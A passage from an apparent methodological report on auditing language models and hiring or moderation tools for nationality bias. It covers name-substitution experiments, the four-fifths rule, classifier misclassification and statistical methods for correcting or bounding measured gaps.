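Facchini's data give realistic values. In the September 2025 run of GPT-4.1, the average investments for names of the same origin and gender had a standard deviation of €4,643, while randomness between calls would have produced only €2,677. The names themselves therefore account for a standard deviation of about €3,800. With six names per origin and 150 calls each, the standard error of one origin's average is about €1,900:

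| Design for one origin group | Total calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 names, 150 calls each | 900 | €1,895 |
| 6 names, 1,500 calls each | 9,000 | €1,587 |
| 12 names, 75 calls each | 900 | €1,547 |

Doubling the number of names at no extra cost does slightly more good than making ten times as many calls.

Treating the calls as the unit of sampling can make weak evidence look conclusive. Facchini repeated the test on the same version of GPT-4.1 a year later and again five weeks after that. The table shows how much more or less each group received than White American founders, in standard deviations:

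| Origin group | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Kurdish | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Han Chinese | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Latinx | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

The French advantage disappeared within a year. The p-value for that change is below 0.001 if every call to the model is treated as an independent observation, but 0.13 if each name is treated as one observation and the result is corrected for the nine effects tested. In 13 of 16 runs of various models, leaving out a single name reversed the sign of at least one origin effect, although every effect that reversed was small (0.10 or less).

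The elite-university effect in the same study is much better supported. Founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua received more money than those from less prestigious universities in all 16 runs. Every name appeared with both kinds of university, so differences between names cancel out. A test of national origin by name can't cancel them this way, because the auditor can't give the same name two origins.

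Long lists of full names can also reuse a small set of parts. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo's 5,000 full names per group come from 150 first names and surnames, so a bootstrap or significance test has to resample those parts to give accurate error margins. Pelosio and colleagues base their error margins on three random draws from the same ten names per nationality, so the margins don't reflect how results would change with ten different names. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), an audit of race and gender bias, handles this better by modeling the variation between names and repeating its analysis with each name left out, though it had only five names for each combination of race and gender.

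The auditor also has to decide whether to sample distinct names or the people who bear them. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* cites a study of a century of first names in Israel's population registry, in which names with more than 100 bearers covered 91% of people but were only 2.9% of distinct names. Drawing at random from a list of distinct names would therefore produce mostly rare ones, which give weak signals of nationality and are split into fragments by tokenizers. Drawing each name in proportion to its number of bearers gives a closer estimate of how a model would treat the country's people, including those whose names it would associate with another country.

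## What audits of hiring tools and moderation systems have found

Recent tests of language models in hiring mostly find small or no average penalties for names that suggest a foreign origin. Few compare individual countries. Most compare broad groups such as "Arab" and "European", or the racial categories used in US official statistics. There is less evidence on moderation, and it is older and concerns names mentioned in posts rather than the names of the people who wrote them.

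### Résumé tests that vary foreign or immigrant origin

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) tested how a language model scores freelance programmers in France. The researchers built 10,800 artificial profiles from data on a large European freelance marketplace and paired each with 16 project descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the marketplace used, then scored all 172,800 pairs out of 10. The first names suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arabic man, so the test can't distinguish Moroccans from Algerians, or either from French citizens with Arabic names.

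On average, an Arabic name changed the score by +0.001 points, which was not statistically significant, while too little experience lowered it by 2.25 points. But the name's effect depended on the rest of the profile. When everything else matched the project perfectly, an Arabic name lowered the score by 0.026 points. The effect was 0.068 points more negative for freelancers with no completed projects and 0.071 points more positive for those with too little experience.

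The near-zero average therefore depends on the mix of profiles the researchers created. A third of the profiles had too little experience, and that third alone adds about 0.024 points to the average for Arabic names, nearly cancelling the penalty. Real freelancers come in a different mix, so their average could be slightly positive or slightly negative. All of these effects are tiny next to the scores' standard deviation of 1.3 points and would matter mainly when two candidates were almost tied. The model relied more on gender and ethnicity when Hoffmann and colleagues had it compare profiles side by side than when it scored them one at a time.

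Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, used only three names: John Smith, Juan Carlos Rodriguez and Omar Al-Hassan. Four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, scored identical candidates out of 10 in 30 scenarios, six of them about hiring research scientists. Al-Hassan averaged 0.094 points more than Smith, and Rodriguez 0.073 more, but neither difference was significant. The researchers conclude that alignment training has eliminated measurable discrimination by name, but one name per origin is too few to support that conclusion. In Facchini's investment test, which had six names per origin, leaving out one name often reversed the sign of a small effect.

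Changing the candidate's university made more difference:

| | Higher prestige | Lower prestige |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | MIT: 7.758 | Framingham State: 7.467 |
| **Latin America** | UNAM, Mexico: 7.525 | Guayaquil, Ecuador: 7.447 |

Across the two columns, the US universities have an average advantage of 0.126 points, which Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache call the country effect. In the hiring scenarios it was 0.187 points. Nearly all of the overall effect comes from the first column, where MIT scores 0.233 points higher than UNAM, while in the second Framingham State scores only 0.020 points higher than Guayaquil. MIT is also much more prestigious than UNAM, which ranks between 100th and 200th in the world, so the country effect may be mostly a prestige effect. Comparing universities of equal rank in different countries would be a better test.

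*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with yes-or-no questions about people in short biographies that differed only in the first name. All 19 called people with Arab names hireable more often than people with White names, by 7.6 percentage points on average, and the difference was significant for 12 of them. But most of the models were less likely to call people with Arab names warm, self-disciplined or good communicators, by 2.4 to 2.6 points on average.

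Törnberg suggests that developers may have trained their models against the best-known kind of name discrimination and overcorrected. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) found a pattern that fits this explanation. Llama 3 recommended noticeably different occupations for people from different countries, but the version trained to follow instructions spread its recommendations much more evenly. If Törnberg is right, an auditor who asks only whether a model would hire someone is testing the behavior that developers have worked on most. An employer who asks the model to rate communication skills may get a bias in the opposite direction.

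Törnberg drew candidate names from voter records in six southern US states, in a dataset with no separate category for Arabs. To choose the Arab names, Törnberg used an embedding model to find the 20 male and 20 female names most closely associated with phrases such as "Arab person", compared with phrases for the other groups. The audited models probably recognise such names well, which avoids the problem of weak signals. But the result may not hold for Arabs with less distinctive names, and it does not show whether the models treat, for example, Egyptians and Iraqis differently.

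Keita and colleagues took their Arab names from lists that earlier experimenters had validated. They used 670 to 1,452 distinct full names for each of six groups, far more than most such studies use. Across five models, estimated salaries differed less consistently between the groups than between men and women. The group differences can't be attributed to names alone, because each group's résumés also included a group-specific clause about memberships and, for some groups, languages.

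A hiring tool can also treat nationalities differently without seeing any names. *Invisible Filters* (2025) had GPT-4o and a Gemini model score anonymised interview transcripts from 100 British and 100 Indian job seekers. The Indian transcripts got lower scores on all four measures, and the gap was related to sentence complexity and range of vocabulary. This gap doesn't prove bias, because the two groups gave different answers. The researchers then added 60 Indian names to the Indian transcripts, varying gender, caste and region, and found no significant effects. They didn't test British names, so the experiment can't show whether the models score the same transcript lower with an Indian name than with a British one.

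*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* provides a better list of names for a hiring test in one country. It has 40 German and Turkish names, ten for each combination of gender and ethnicity. The researchers chose first names common among people born in 1985, to match the applicants' stated age, and paired each surname with both a man's and a woman's first name. They used the list to study how models write résumés, but it would also suit a test of how models screen them.

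### What studies of US racial groups add

Studies of race in the United States use larger samples and suggest that results for one model can soon become out of date. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 24,024 pairs of applications to each of 14 models released over three years. Models that favoured names typical of White people also tended to favour men's names. The direction of racial bias reversed between model generations, so the near-zero result for Arabic names on Gemini 2.0 Flash is weak evidence about newer models.

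*The Audit Decides the Verdict* covered hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only by name. None of its 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, according to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). Switching between rating and ranking changed the results about as much as changing the applicants' demographics did. This fits Hoffmann and colleagues' preliminary finding with rankings, so an auditor should test a hiring tool in the format the employer uses.

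Averages may also hide effects on individuals. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) studies résumé summaries written by models and argues that finding bias in them requires comparing versions of the same résumé, one résumé at a time. Its names and job data come from the United States, and the researchers warn that the findings may not hold in other countries.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), an audit of records from one vendor's deployed screening tool, found larger disparities than most of these experiments. It used applicants' self-reported race. The data covered 4 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,700 job postings, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026). About 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for positions where the tool recommended their group at less than four fifths of the rate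 of the most-recommended group.

When the researchers pooled all the positions, the disparity fell below that threshold. A tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs can look fair overall. This problem would be harder to solve for nationality because the groups would be small. The average posting attracted about 2,350 applications, so a nationality that made up 1% of applicants would have only about 24 people per posting, and a name classifier might assign half of them to another country.

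### The four-fifths rule and New York's law

The four-fifths rule compares how often a tool selects members of different groups. If s_g is the selection rate of group g and s_max is the highest rate of any group, the impact ratio is

r_g = s_g / s_max

Under guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, also called disparate impact. The rule helps agencies decide which cases to examine, but a low ratio doesn't by itself prove that an employer broke the law. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* counted a position as having adverse impact only if the difference was also statistically significant.

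The rule now has much less support from federal agencies. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* notes that the EEOC took down its 2022 guidance on AI in January 2025, and the EEOC and the Justice Department have since turned against disparate-impact cases. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and neither agency can repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue and use a low ratio as part of their evidence.

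Neither the federal guidelines nor New York City's law requires the calculation for each nationality. Under the guidelines, employers should keep records by sex and by broad racial and ethnic group, so Russians and Belarusians would usually both count as White.

New York City's Local Law 144 has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The audits must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. They use the racial and ethnic categories that large employers report to the federal government: Hispanic or Latino, White, Black, Asian, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, Native American or Alaska Native, and two or more races. The law doesn't require ratios by national origin, and it sets no minimum ratio for a tool to meet. Facchini notes that one audit can serve as evidence for up to a year, although the model behind a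 tool may change within that time.

An employer can therefore comply fully without finding out how its tool treats Belarusians. Combining nationalities can hide bias in the same way as combining jobs. If a tool favoured Indian applicants and marked down Filipinos, the ratio for "Asian" could look normal.

### How a tool that fails the rule can appear to pass

An auditor who wanted to apply the four-fifths rule to nationality could use names, but the classifier's errors would change the ratio. Take the company with 900 Russian and 100 Belarusian applicants again, and the classifier that correctly labels 95% of the Russians and half of the Belarusians. The company's tool selects 60% of Russians and 45% of Belarusians, and the classifier's errors are random within each nationality:

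| | Russia | Belarus | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True nationality** | 540 of 900 (60%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 0.75 |
| **Assigned nationality** | 535.5 of 905 (59.2%) | 49.5 of 95 (52.1%) | 0.88 |

(Some counts include half a person because they are expected numbers.) The tool fails the rule, but the auditor reports that it passes. Of the 95 people labeled Belarusian, 45 are Russians, and the tool selected 27 of them.

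The tool would also pass a test of statistical significance if the audit used assigned nationalities. The p-value for the difference would then be about 0.18, well above the usual threshold of 0.05, compared with about 0.004 using true nationalities.

With this classifier and this mix of applicants, the measured ratio falls below 0.8 only when the true ratio is below about 0.59. A tool with a true ratio of exactly 0.8 would have a measured ratio of 0.90. Even a tool that rejected every Belarusian would have a measured ratio of 0.50, because the group labeled Belarusian includes Russians.

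If the classifier's errors are related to the outcome, an acceptable tool can also appear to fail. Suppose the tool selects 60% of Russians, 36% of the Belarusians whom the classifier recognises and 72% of those it labels as Russian. Overall, the tool selects 54% of Belarusians, so the true ratio is 0.90, but the measured ratio is 0.78. This could happen if the tool marked down recognisably Belarusian names and the other Belarusians had unusually strong applications.

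Even with perfect records, 100 Belarusians are too few to estimate the ratio precisely. The 95% confidence interval around the true ratio of 0.75 runs from about 0.60 to 0.94, which spans the threshold. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes research that had the same difficulty with race and gender. The impact ratios showed some disparities but were too imprecise to support strong conclusions, so the researchers turned to experiments that changed only names and pronouns.

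### Names mentioned in posts

Moderation systems decide which posts to remove, hide or send to a human reviewer. The best-known test by nationality predates current language models and used small classifiers trained on Twitter data. *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity* (Barriere and Cifuentes, 2024) started with 8,891 real English tweets. A program replaced the names of people in each tweet with common names from one country, taken from Wikidata, keeping the gender the same. It made 50 random versions of each tweet for each country. Barriere and Cifuentes then counted how often four classifiers changed their labels.

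The study's abstract says that "certain country names" changed hate-speech detection by up to 23% and negative emotions such as anger by up to 60%. Both figures actually come from swapping personal names, such as replacing Alexander with a Moroccan name. The experiment didn't replace words like "Morocco". The table shows the change in the number of tweets that got each label, compared with the original tweets:

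| Names from | Hateful | Offensive | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United Kingdom** | +23.5% | +4.8% | +2.7% |
| **United States** | +22.0% | +6.1% | +4.0% |
| **India** | +10.0% | −1.6% | +8.7% |
| **Poland** | +9.5% | −1.3% | −2.4% |
| **Turkey** | +7.5% | −0.3% | +4.8% |
| **Morocco** | +2.0% | −4.9% | +60.3% |

In the hate-speech test, British and American names unexpectedly made a "hateful" label more likely, though the effect was small in absolute terms. British names raised the number of hateful labels by 23.5% but lowered the number of non-hateful ones by only 0.2%. Since tweets that gain one label lose the other, only about 1% of tweets can have been labeled hateful at the start, and the increase amounts to about two tweets per thousand.

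The effect on anger is much larger. The emotion classifier gives each tweet one of four labels, so gains and losses across the labels must cancel out. The published changes for all 15 countries are consistent with about 18% of the tweets originally being labeled angry. Moroccan names would have raised that share to about 28%, changing the label to angry for roughly one tweet in ten.

The effect is much larger for Moroccan names than for those of any other country, including Turkey. If a stereotype about Muslims were the cause, Turkish names would probably show a larger effect than they do. A few unusual names in the Moroccan list might explain part of the effect, and results for individual names could show whether they do.

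Names from all 15 countries made sentiment more negative than in the original tweets. Part of each change may come from the substitution itself, since Barriere and Cifuentes suspect that the inserted names made some tweets unnatural. Comparing British names with Moroccan names is therefore safer than comparing either with the original. Barriere and Cifuentes also found that, among versions of the same tweet, sentiment tended to be more positive when the name was more familiar to the underlying language model, though the correlation was weak, at about 0.14.

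The experiment measures inconsistency and can't show which label was right, because Barriere and Cifuentes used no human judgments of whether the tweets were hateful. A higher rate for British names could mean that the classifier wrongly flags harmless posts about British people, which would mostly harm the people who write them, or that it misses abuse aimed at Moroccans, which would harm the people targeted.

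Törnberg's study includes a newer test of names mentioned in a text, using biographies instead of posts. Models labeled people with Black names as aggressive 1.2 percentage points more often than people with White names. The difference went in this direction in 18 of the 19 models but was significant in only one. For Arab names, 16 models were more likely to label the person as emotional, by 1.9 points on average. These effects are far smaller than Morocco's 10-point rise in anger, but the tasks, names and models all differ, so the comparison doesn't show that models have improved.

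### Names of the people who write posts

People whose posts are removed usually want to know whether the system treats people like them differently. Swapping the names in a post doesn't answer this, because those names often belong to someone other than the author. For example, a post that mentions Youssef may have been written by Emily, and Youssef's own posts may not name anyone.

If a moderation system removes more posts that mention names of a certain nationality, it can still indirectly remove more posts by authors of that nationality. Suppose a system removes 2% of ordinary posts and 3% of posts that mention a Moroccan name. If 30% of Moroccan users' posts mention such names, compared with 5% of other users' posts, the system removes 2.3% of Moroccan users' posts and 2.05% of other users' posts. The gap between the two groups is 0.25 percentage points, a quarter of the one-point effect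 of mentioning a Moroccan name. If the auditor also had to infer the authors' nationality from their names, random errors in that inference would shrink the measured gap further.

Törnberg tested dialect as a clue about the author. The models labeled the same short messages toxic 9.1 points more often when they were written in African American English than in standard American English, and angry 15.3 points more often. All 19 models showed the difference for anger, and 18 showed it for toxicity. Törnberg didn't test names on those two labels, so the study can't show whether a name would have a similar effect.

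An experiment that changes only the author's name can't show whether a moderation model also reacts to non-native English. A records audit could detect such a reaction, but the auditor would still have to find out whether one group's posts broke the rules more often. Many users also post under nicknames, which a classifier can't reliably match to any country.

### Names that a model produces

Ming and colleagues used NameBERT for a third purpose, labeling the names in a model's answers to SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The correct answer to 1,041 of them is a person's name. They wanted to know whether a model that fails to give the correct Japanese name, for example, gives an English one instead. They concentrated on GPT-4o because Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer about 60% of the questions.

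GPT-4o answered 33.6% of the questions correctly. NameBERT sorted the correct names and GPT-4o's wrong names into 12 ethnic groups. Accuracy varied substantially between groups and was not highest for English names, the largest group. The wrong names had roughly the same mix of groups as the correct names. Ming and colleagues conclude that the main concern is unequal accuracy, and that GPT-4o's errors don't shift strongly towards any group.

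The version of NameBERT that the researchers used gets the group wrong for about one name in five. With the same 12 groups, it was right for 80.6% of academics' names and 79.9% of Wikipedia names. Its errors affect the two findings differently.

The differences in accuracy are probably larger than they appear, although with 12 groups a few could be smaller. If two groups' true accuracies were 30% and 40%, and 80% of the assignments to each group were correct, the measured difference would be 6 points instead of 10. Even a correctly measured difference might only mean that the questions about one group were harder.

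The errors weaken the second finding more, since they make any two mixes of names look more alike. Suppose there were only two groups, English and other, and NameBERT correctly labeled 80% of each. If English names made up 40% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones, the measured shares would be 44% and 50%, a difference of 6 points instead of 10.

GPT-4o gave at most 691 wrong names, so sampling error alone is nearly 4 points in either direction for a share near one half. A true shift of 6 points would appear as 3.6 points, which could easily be mistaken for chance. The data are therefore good evidence against a very large shift towards English names, but not against a moderate one.

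Similar overall mixes also don't show that GPT-4o replaces Japanese names with other Japanese names. It could give English names for Japanese people and Japanese names for English people equally often without changing the totals. A more direct test would compare each wrong name with the correct answer to the same question, but NameBERT could then mislabel either name. If GPT-4o always stayed within the right group and NameBERT's errors on the two names were independent, NameBERT would label both correctly only 64% of the time, so up to about a third of the pairs would wrongly look like substitutions between groups.

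The correct label for a wrong answer isn't always clear, because the name may belong to one real person, several people or nobody. The useful question is then which group readers would associate with the name. NameBERT's training labels record the countries where academics work, so they only approximate that association. GPT-4o may also produce more typical names than real people have. NameBERT would then label the wrong answers more accurately than the correct ones, and the mix of nationalities could differ between the two sets even if GPT-4o never favoured any group.

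## Correcting or bounding the error

An auditor who knows how often a classifier confuses two countries can often calculate the true averages for those countries from the measured ones. Without that knowledge, the auditor can still rule out some values of the gap between them. Every method requires either more information, such as a survey of some applicants, or an assumption about how names relate to outcomes.

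### Working back from a validation sample

A validation sample is a subset of the audited people whose true nationality the auditor learns, usually by asking them. Suppose a company has 90,000 Russian and 10,000 Belarusian applicants, with the same classifier and shortlist rates as before. The measured shortlist rates are 39.4% for applicants labeled Russian and 34.7% for those labeled Belarusian, a gap of 4.7 points. The auditor asks 200 people with each label for their nationality and finds that about 189 of those labeled Russian (94.5%) and 105 of those labeled Belarusian (52.6%) are labeled correctly.

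These shares are the two precisions. If errors are random within each nationality, each measured rate is a known mixture of the two true rates, and the auditor can divide by the shrinkage factor:

true gap = 4.7 / (0.945 + 0.526 − 1) = 4.7 / 0.471 = 10 points

Precision depends on the mix of applicants, so this works only if the sample comes from the audited group. An auditor who has to borrow a sample from another company should use its recalls instead, because they depend less on the mix. With recalls of 95% and 50%, the numbers of people with each label give two equations for the true numbers of Russians (R) and Belarusians (B):

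0.95·R + 0.50·B = 90,500

0.05·R + 0.50·B = 9,500

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.90·R = 81,000, so R is 90,000 and B is 10,000. Solving the same equations with the shortlisted counts on the right (35,700 and 3,300) gives 36,000 shortlisted Russians and 3,000 shortlisted Belarusians. These counts give the correct shortlisting rates, 40% for Russians and 30% for Belarusians.

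With more countries, the auditor inverts a matrix. If Π_jk is the share of people assigned to country j who truly belong to country k, the measured averages are m = Πμ, so

μ = Π⁻¹m

Solving the equations can also correct a reversed gap, which no single shrinkage factor can do. In the earlier example with Polish, Mexican and Peruvian applicants, Mexicans appeared to do 6.8 points worse than Poles. The solution gives the true rates of 45% for Mexicans and 20% for Peruvians, which puts Mexicans 5 points ahead of Poles.

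### When two countries are hard to tell apart

Dividing by a small number also magnifies random error. The next table keeps the 100,000 applicants, the Russian recall of 95% and the survey of 200 people per label, and varies only the Belarusian recall. The true gap is always 10 points. The approximate intervals include sampling error in both the outcomes and the survey.

| Recall, Belarus | Reported gap | 95% interval after correction |
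|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 points | 8.3 to 11.7 |
| 50% | 4.7 points | 7.3 to 12.7 |
| 30% | 3.2 points | 5.8 to 14.2 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | −7 to 27 |

In the last row, the classifier labels 10% of Belarusians and 5% of Russians as Belarusian, so the label carries hardly any information. The correction multiplies every error by almost twelve. The corrected estimate is right on average, but a single audit could give almost any result.

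A random sample of 400 applicants would include only about 38 people labeled Belarusian, which would widen the interval in the second row to between 6 and 14 points. Sampling equal numbers from each label avoids this without asking more people.

### When the errors are not random

Inverting the matrix doesn't help if the errors depend on the outcome. In one of the earlier cases, the company shortlisted 40% of the Belarusians the classifier labeled Belarusian but 20% of those it labeled Russian. The reported gap was −1.1 points, and dividing it by 0.471 gives −2.3, which is further from the true gap of 10 points.

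The auditor can avoid this by estimating the error rates separately for shortlisted and rejected people. Here, 2.8% of the shortlisted people labeled Russian are Belarusian, and 7.2% of the rejected ones are. Applying each rate to its own group gives the correct number of Belarusians in each, and therefore the true gap of 10 points, without any assumption about why the classifier errs.

Dropping the assumption that errors are random makes the interval much wider, however. If the auditor asks 100 people in each of the four combinations of label and outcome, the interval runs from about −4 to 24 points, even when the errors are in fact random. An auditor who ignored the classifier and compared the shortlist rates of 400 randomly chosen respondents would get −5 to 25. Most of the precision in the earlier table therefore came from assuming random errors. Matching it without that assumption would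 take around thirty times as many respondents.

### Calibrated probabilities

A validation sample can also show whether a classifier is calibrated for the audited group. For example, if it is calibrated, about 30% of the people to whom it assigns a 30% chance of being Belarusian are Belarusian.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for this check. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* scored race probabilities for North Carolina voters by the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct group, where values closer to zero are better. Combining surnames with census blocks gave the right race for 79.6% of voters, compared with 78.5% for the larger census tracts. But blocks had the worse score, −0.607 against −0.585, probably because census errors matter more in small areas. Adding first names may similarly make predictions sharper but less well calibrated, and first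 names follow social class more closely than surnames do.

Good probabilities also require data on how common each name is within each nationality, which few countries publish. Chasalow and colleagues start instead from lists of names typical of each group. In Florida and North Carolina, their method did as well as the standard one, which uses census tables.

### How BIRDiE uses the outcome

BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation) also needs calibrated probabilities, but it makes the opposite assumption to the weighted estimator, that names are unrelated to the outcome within each nationality and place. For example, the model at the company with 600 recognisable names might accept 40% of the nationals of X, whatever their names, and 68% of the comparison group. The auditor would see only that the model accepted 40% of people with recognisable names and 60% of the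 other 1,400.

1. The auditor starts with the probabilities from names, which are 100% for the recognisable names and 28.6% for the others. The weighted estimator provides a first guess at the acceptance rates, 48% for X and 60% for the comparison group.
2. The program updates each person's probability using that person's outcome. The model seems to accept nationals of X less often, so an accepted applicant with an ordinary name becomes less likely to be one (24.2%) and a rejected applicant more likely (34.2%).
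3. The program recalculates the acceptance rates with the new probabilities. They are now 44.6% and 63.3%, and the gap has grown from 12 points to 18.8.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the rates stop changing, at the correct 40% and 68%.

The full method also lets the rates vary by location and other characteristics. Its developers recommend a version in which estimates for areas with few members of a group also draw on data from other areas. This version took 22.6 seconds to run on a laptop for a million voters.

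They tested it on North Carolina voters who had reported their race. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than White voters to be registered Democrats:

| Method | Estimated gap | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted | 24.1 points | −30.5 |
| Thresholded | 32.5 points | −22.1 |
| BIRDiE | 48.5 points | −6.1 |

The improvement is large, but it is less clear how well BIRDiE works for small groups, which matter most in a nationality audit. The published error measure for each group appears to weight error by group size, so a small group can look well estimated even if its rates are far off.

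The developers also warn that country of origin can violate their assumption. Within a broad category such as "Asian", a surname often indicates a particular country, and people from different countries may have different outcomes. When they added nine surname groups to the North Carolina model, the estimated registration rates changed by an average of one percentage point and at most 3.6. An audit by country largely avoids this problem because its categories are finer, though it could still arise on a smaller scale with minorities such as the Koryo-saram.

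Location can also violate the assumption if people live near others with the same surname and the place itself affects the outcome. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) suggests using surnames alone in such cases, though this makes the estimates noisier.

### Bounds without an assumption about names

An auditor may not want to assume that names account for all of nationality's effect or for none of it. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) worked out what the data alone can establish when the auditor has one dataset with names and outcomes and another with names and nationalities, but nothing linking an individual's nationality to their outcome.

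For each name, the auditor knows the share p of people who are nationals of X and the share q whom the model accepts. The share who are both must satisfy

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ share of accepted nationals ≤ min(p, q)

Among the 1,400 people with ordinary names, p is 28.6% and q is 60%, so the share can be anything from 0 to 28.6%. In other words, the 400 nationals of X could account for none of the 840 acceptances or for 400 of them:

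| | Accepted, X | Accepted, comparison group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All 400 rejected** | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 840 of 1,000 (84%) | 60 points |
| **All 400 accepted** | 640 of 1,000 (64%) | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | −20 points |

The gap therefore lies between −20 and 60 points, so it could be positive or negative. A larger applicant pool would not narrow this range, because the range doesn't come from sampling error.

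Kallus and colleagues conclude that any single estimate made from proxies alone is in some sense spurious. That is correct as logic, but the extremes are hard to believe. They require the model to treat nationals of X completely differently from other people with the same names. An auditor can instead ask how different the treatment would have to be to change the conclusion. If d is the number of points by which the model accepts the comparison group more often than nationals of X with the same names, the gap in this example is

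gap = 12 + (4/7)·d

The weighted estimate assumes that d is zero. If the auditor is confident that d is between −10 and 10, the gap is between 6.3 and 17.7 points. The gap would be zero only if the model accepted nationals of X 21 points more often than their namesakes. Readers can debate whether a difference that large is plausible, and the auditor may be able to check by looking at a few dozen résumés.

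Bounds are narrower when names predict either nationality or the outcome well. In one case study, Kallus and colleagues used the applicant's county, income or both as the proxy for race in a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications. All the resulting ranges were wide and included zero as well as the true gap between each racial group and the rest.

The other case study examined an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,891 patients. Genetic variants that affect the right dose differ in frequency between racial groups, so they are a strong proxy for race. The bounds showed that among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others. Names are probably a strong enough proxy for some nationalities but not for others. In Sebo's test, for instance, Vietnamese names were far more distinctive than Nepali ones.

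Bounds are also narrower when the outcome is rare, which makes them more promising for moderation than for hiring. Suppose a system removes 8% of posts by users with recognisable names and 2% of posts by everyone else, with one post per user and the same numbers of people as above. Only 28 of the removed posts then come from users with ordinary names, whose nationality is uncertain. The removal rate is between 2.0 and 7.6 percentage points higher for nationals of X than for other users, so the auditor can be sure of the direction of the difference without assuming anything about names.

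### Grouping countries into regions

An auditor can also merge countries that the classifier confuses. If Mexico and Peru form one group in the three-country example, the group has no misassigned members, so its measured shortlist rate of 28.3% and its 11.7-point gap with Poland are both correct.

But that figure masks Mexicans' advantage over Poles. Opposite effects can even cancel out completely. If the model shortlisted 60% of the 200 Mexicans and 30% of the 400 Peruvians, the combined rate would be 40%, the same as for Poles. The auditor would find no gap, although the model favoured Mexicans over Poles by 20 percentage points and disadvantaged Peruvians by 10.

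Country labels can reveal differences that a regional average hides, even if the labels are poor. Random errors between Mexican and Peruvian labels can't create a difference between the two groups, so any clear difference suggests that the regional average is hiding a real one. An auditor should therefore look at the countries within each region, even if the intervals are wide.

The best groups combine nationalities that the classifier confuses with one another, even if the countries are far apart. Grouping by continent still misplaces Kenyans with Punjabi names, because classifiers label them Indian. The auditor should also choose the groups before looking at outcomes, because with dozens of countries it is easy to find a grouping that produces or removes a gap.

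### Asking people instead

Self-report avoids most of these problems. It can also separate citizenship, birthplace and ancestry, which inference from names mixes together, if the questionnaire asks about each one that matters to the audit.

The main weakness of surveying applicants about their nationality is non-response. Kallus and colleagues note that patients are reluctant to tell health insurers their race for fear of discrimination, and job applicants may feel the same about nationality. Non-response distorts the measured gap in shortlist rates if willingness to answer depends on the outcome. Suppose the company surveys its 100,000 applicants after the decision. Russians respond at the same rate whether or not they were shortlisted, but 60% of shortlisted Belarusians respond and only 40% of rejected ones do. The shortlist rate among Belarusian respondents is then 39.1% instead of the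 true 30%, and the gap nearly disappears.

Asking before the decision reduces this risk, provided that applicants believe their answer won't affect it. US lending rules offer a model which, according to Chen and colleagues, lets lenders invite applicants to identify themselves voluntarily, on the understanding that the information is used only to check compliance. A name classifier also helps, because the auditor has everyone's name and outcome and can check whether people with certain labels or outcomes responded less often.

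Regulators differ on whether to ask people about protected traits or infer them. Xin and colleagues report that Colorado's draft rules for testing insurers and a New York insurance circular both contemplate inferring these traits when direct data are missing. The European Union has instead made it easier to use real data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists ethnic origin among the "special categories" of personal data, which organisations may process only on limited grounds. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, added Article 4a to the AI Act, which provides a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias.

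The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) summarises the conditions. The use must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must not be sufficient. The organisation must limit re-use, secure the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Developers of AI systems can rely on the article, and so can employers that use a hiring tool, if they need the data to detect discrimination that EU law prohibits. The article doesn't require anyone to test for bias. The AI Act's main requirements for hiring tools, originally due in August 2026, now apply from December 2, 2027.

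The European Commission had proposed a looser standard, requiring only necessity. According to the National Law Review, EU data protection authorities objected in January 2026 and asked for strict necessity and strong safeguards. The final text adopted the stricter wording. The general rules may still change. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that member states agreed on a position on a separate data law in October 2026.

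These conditions favour a small validation sample over a nationality record for every applicant. A company would still have to explain why a name-substitution test with invented applicants isn't enough. It could answer that such a test doesn't estimate the gap between real applicants of different nationalities. The auditor can still correct the error after deleting the nationality data by keeping the confusion matrix, which is only a table of counts, although very small counts could identify people.

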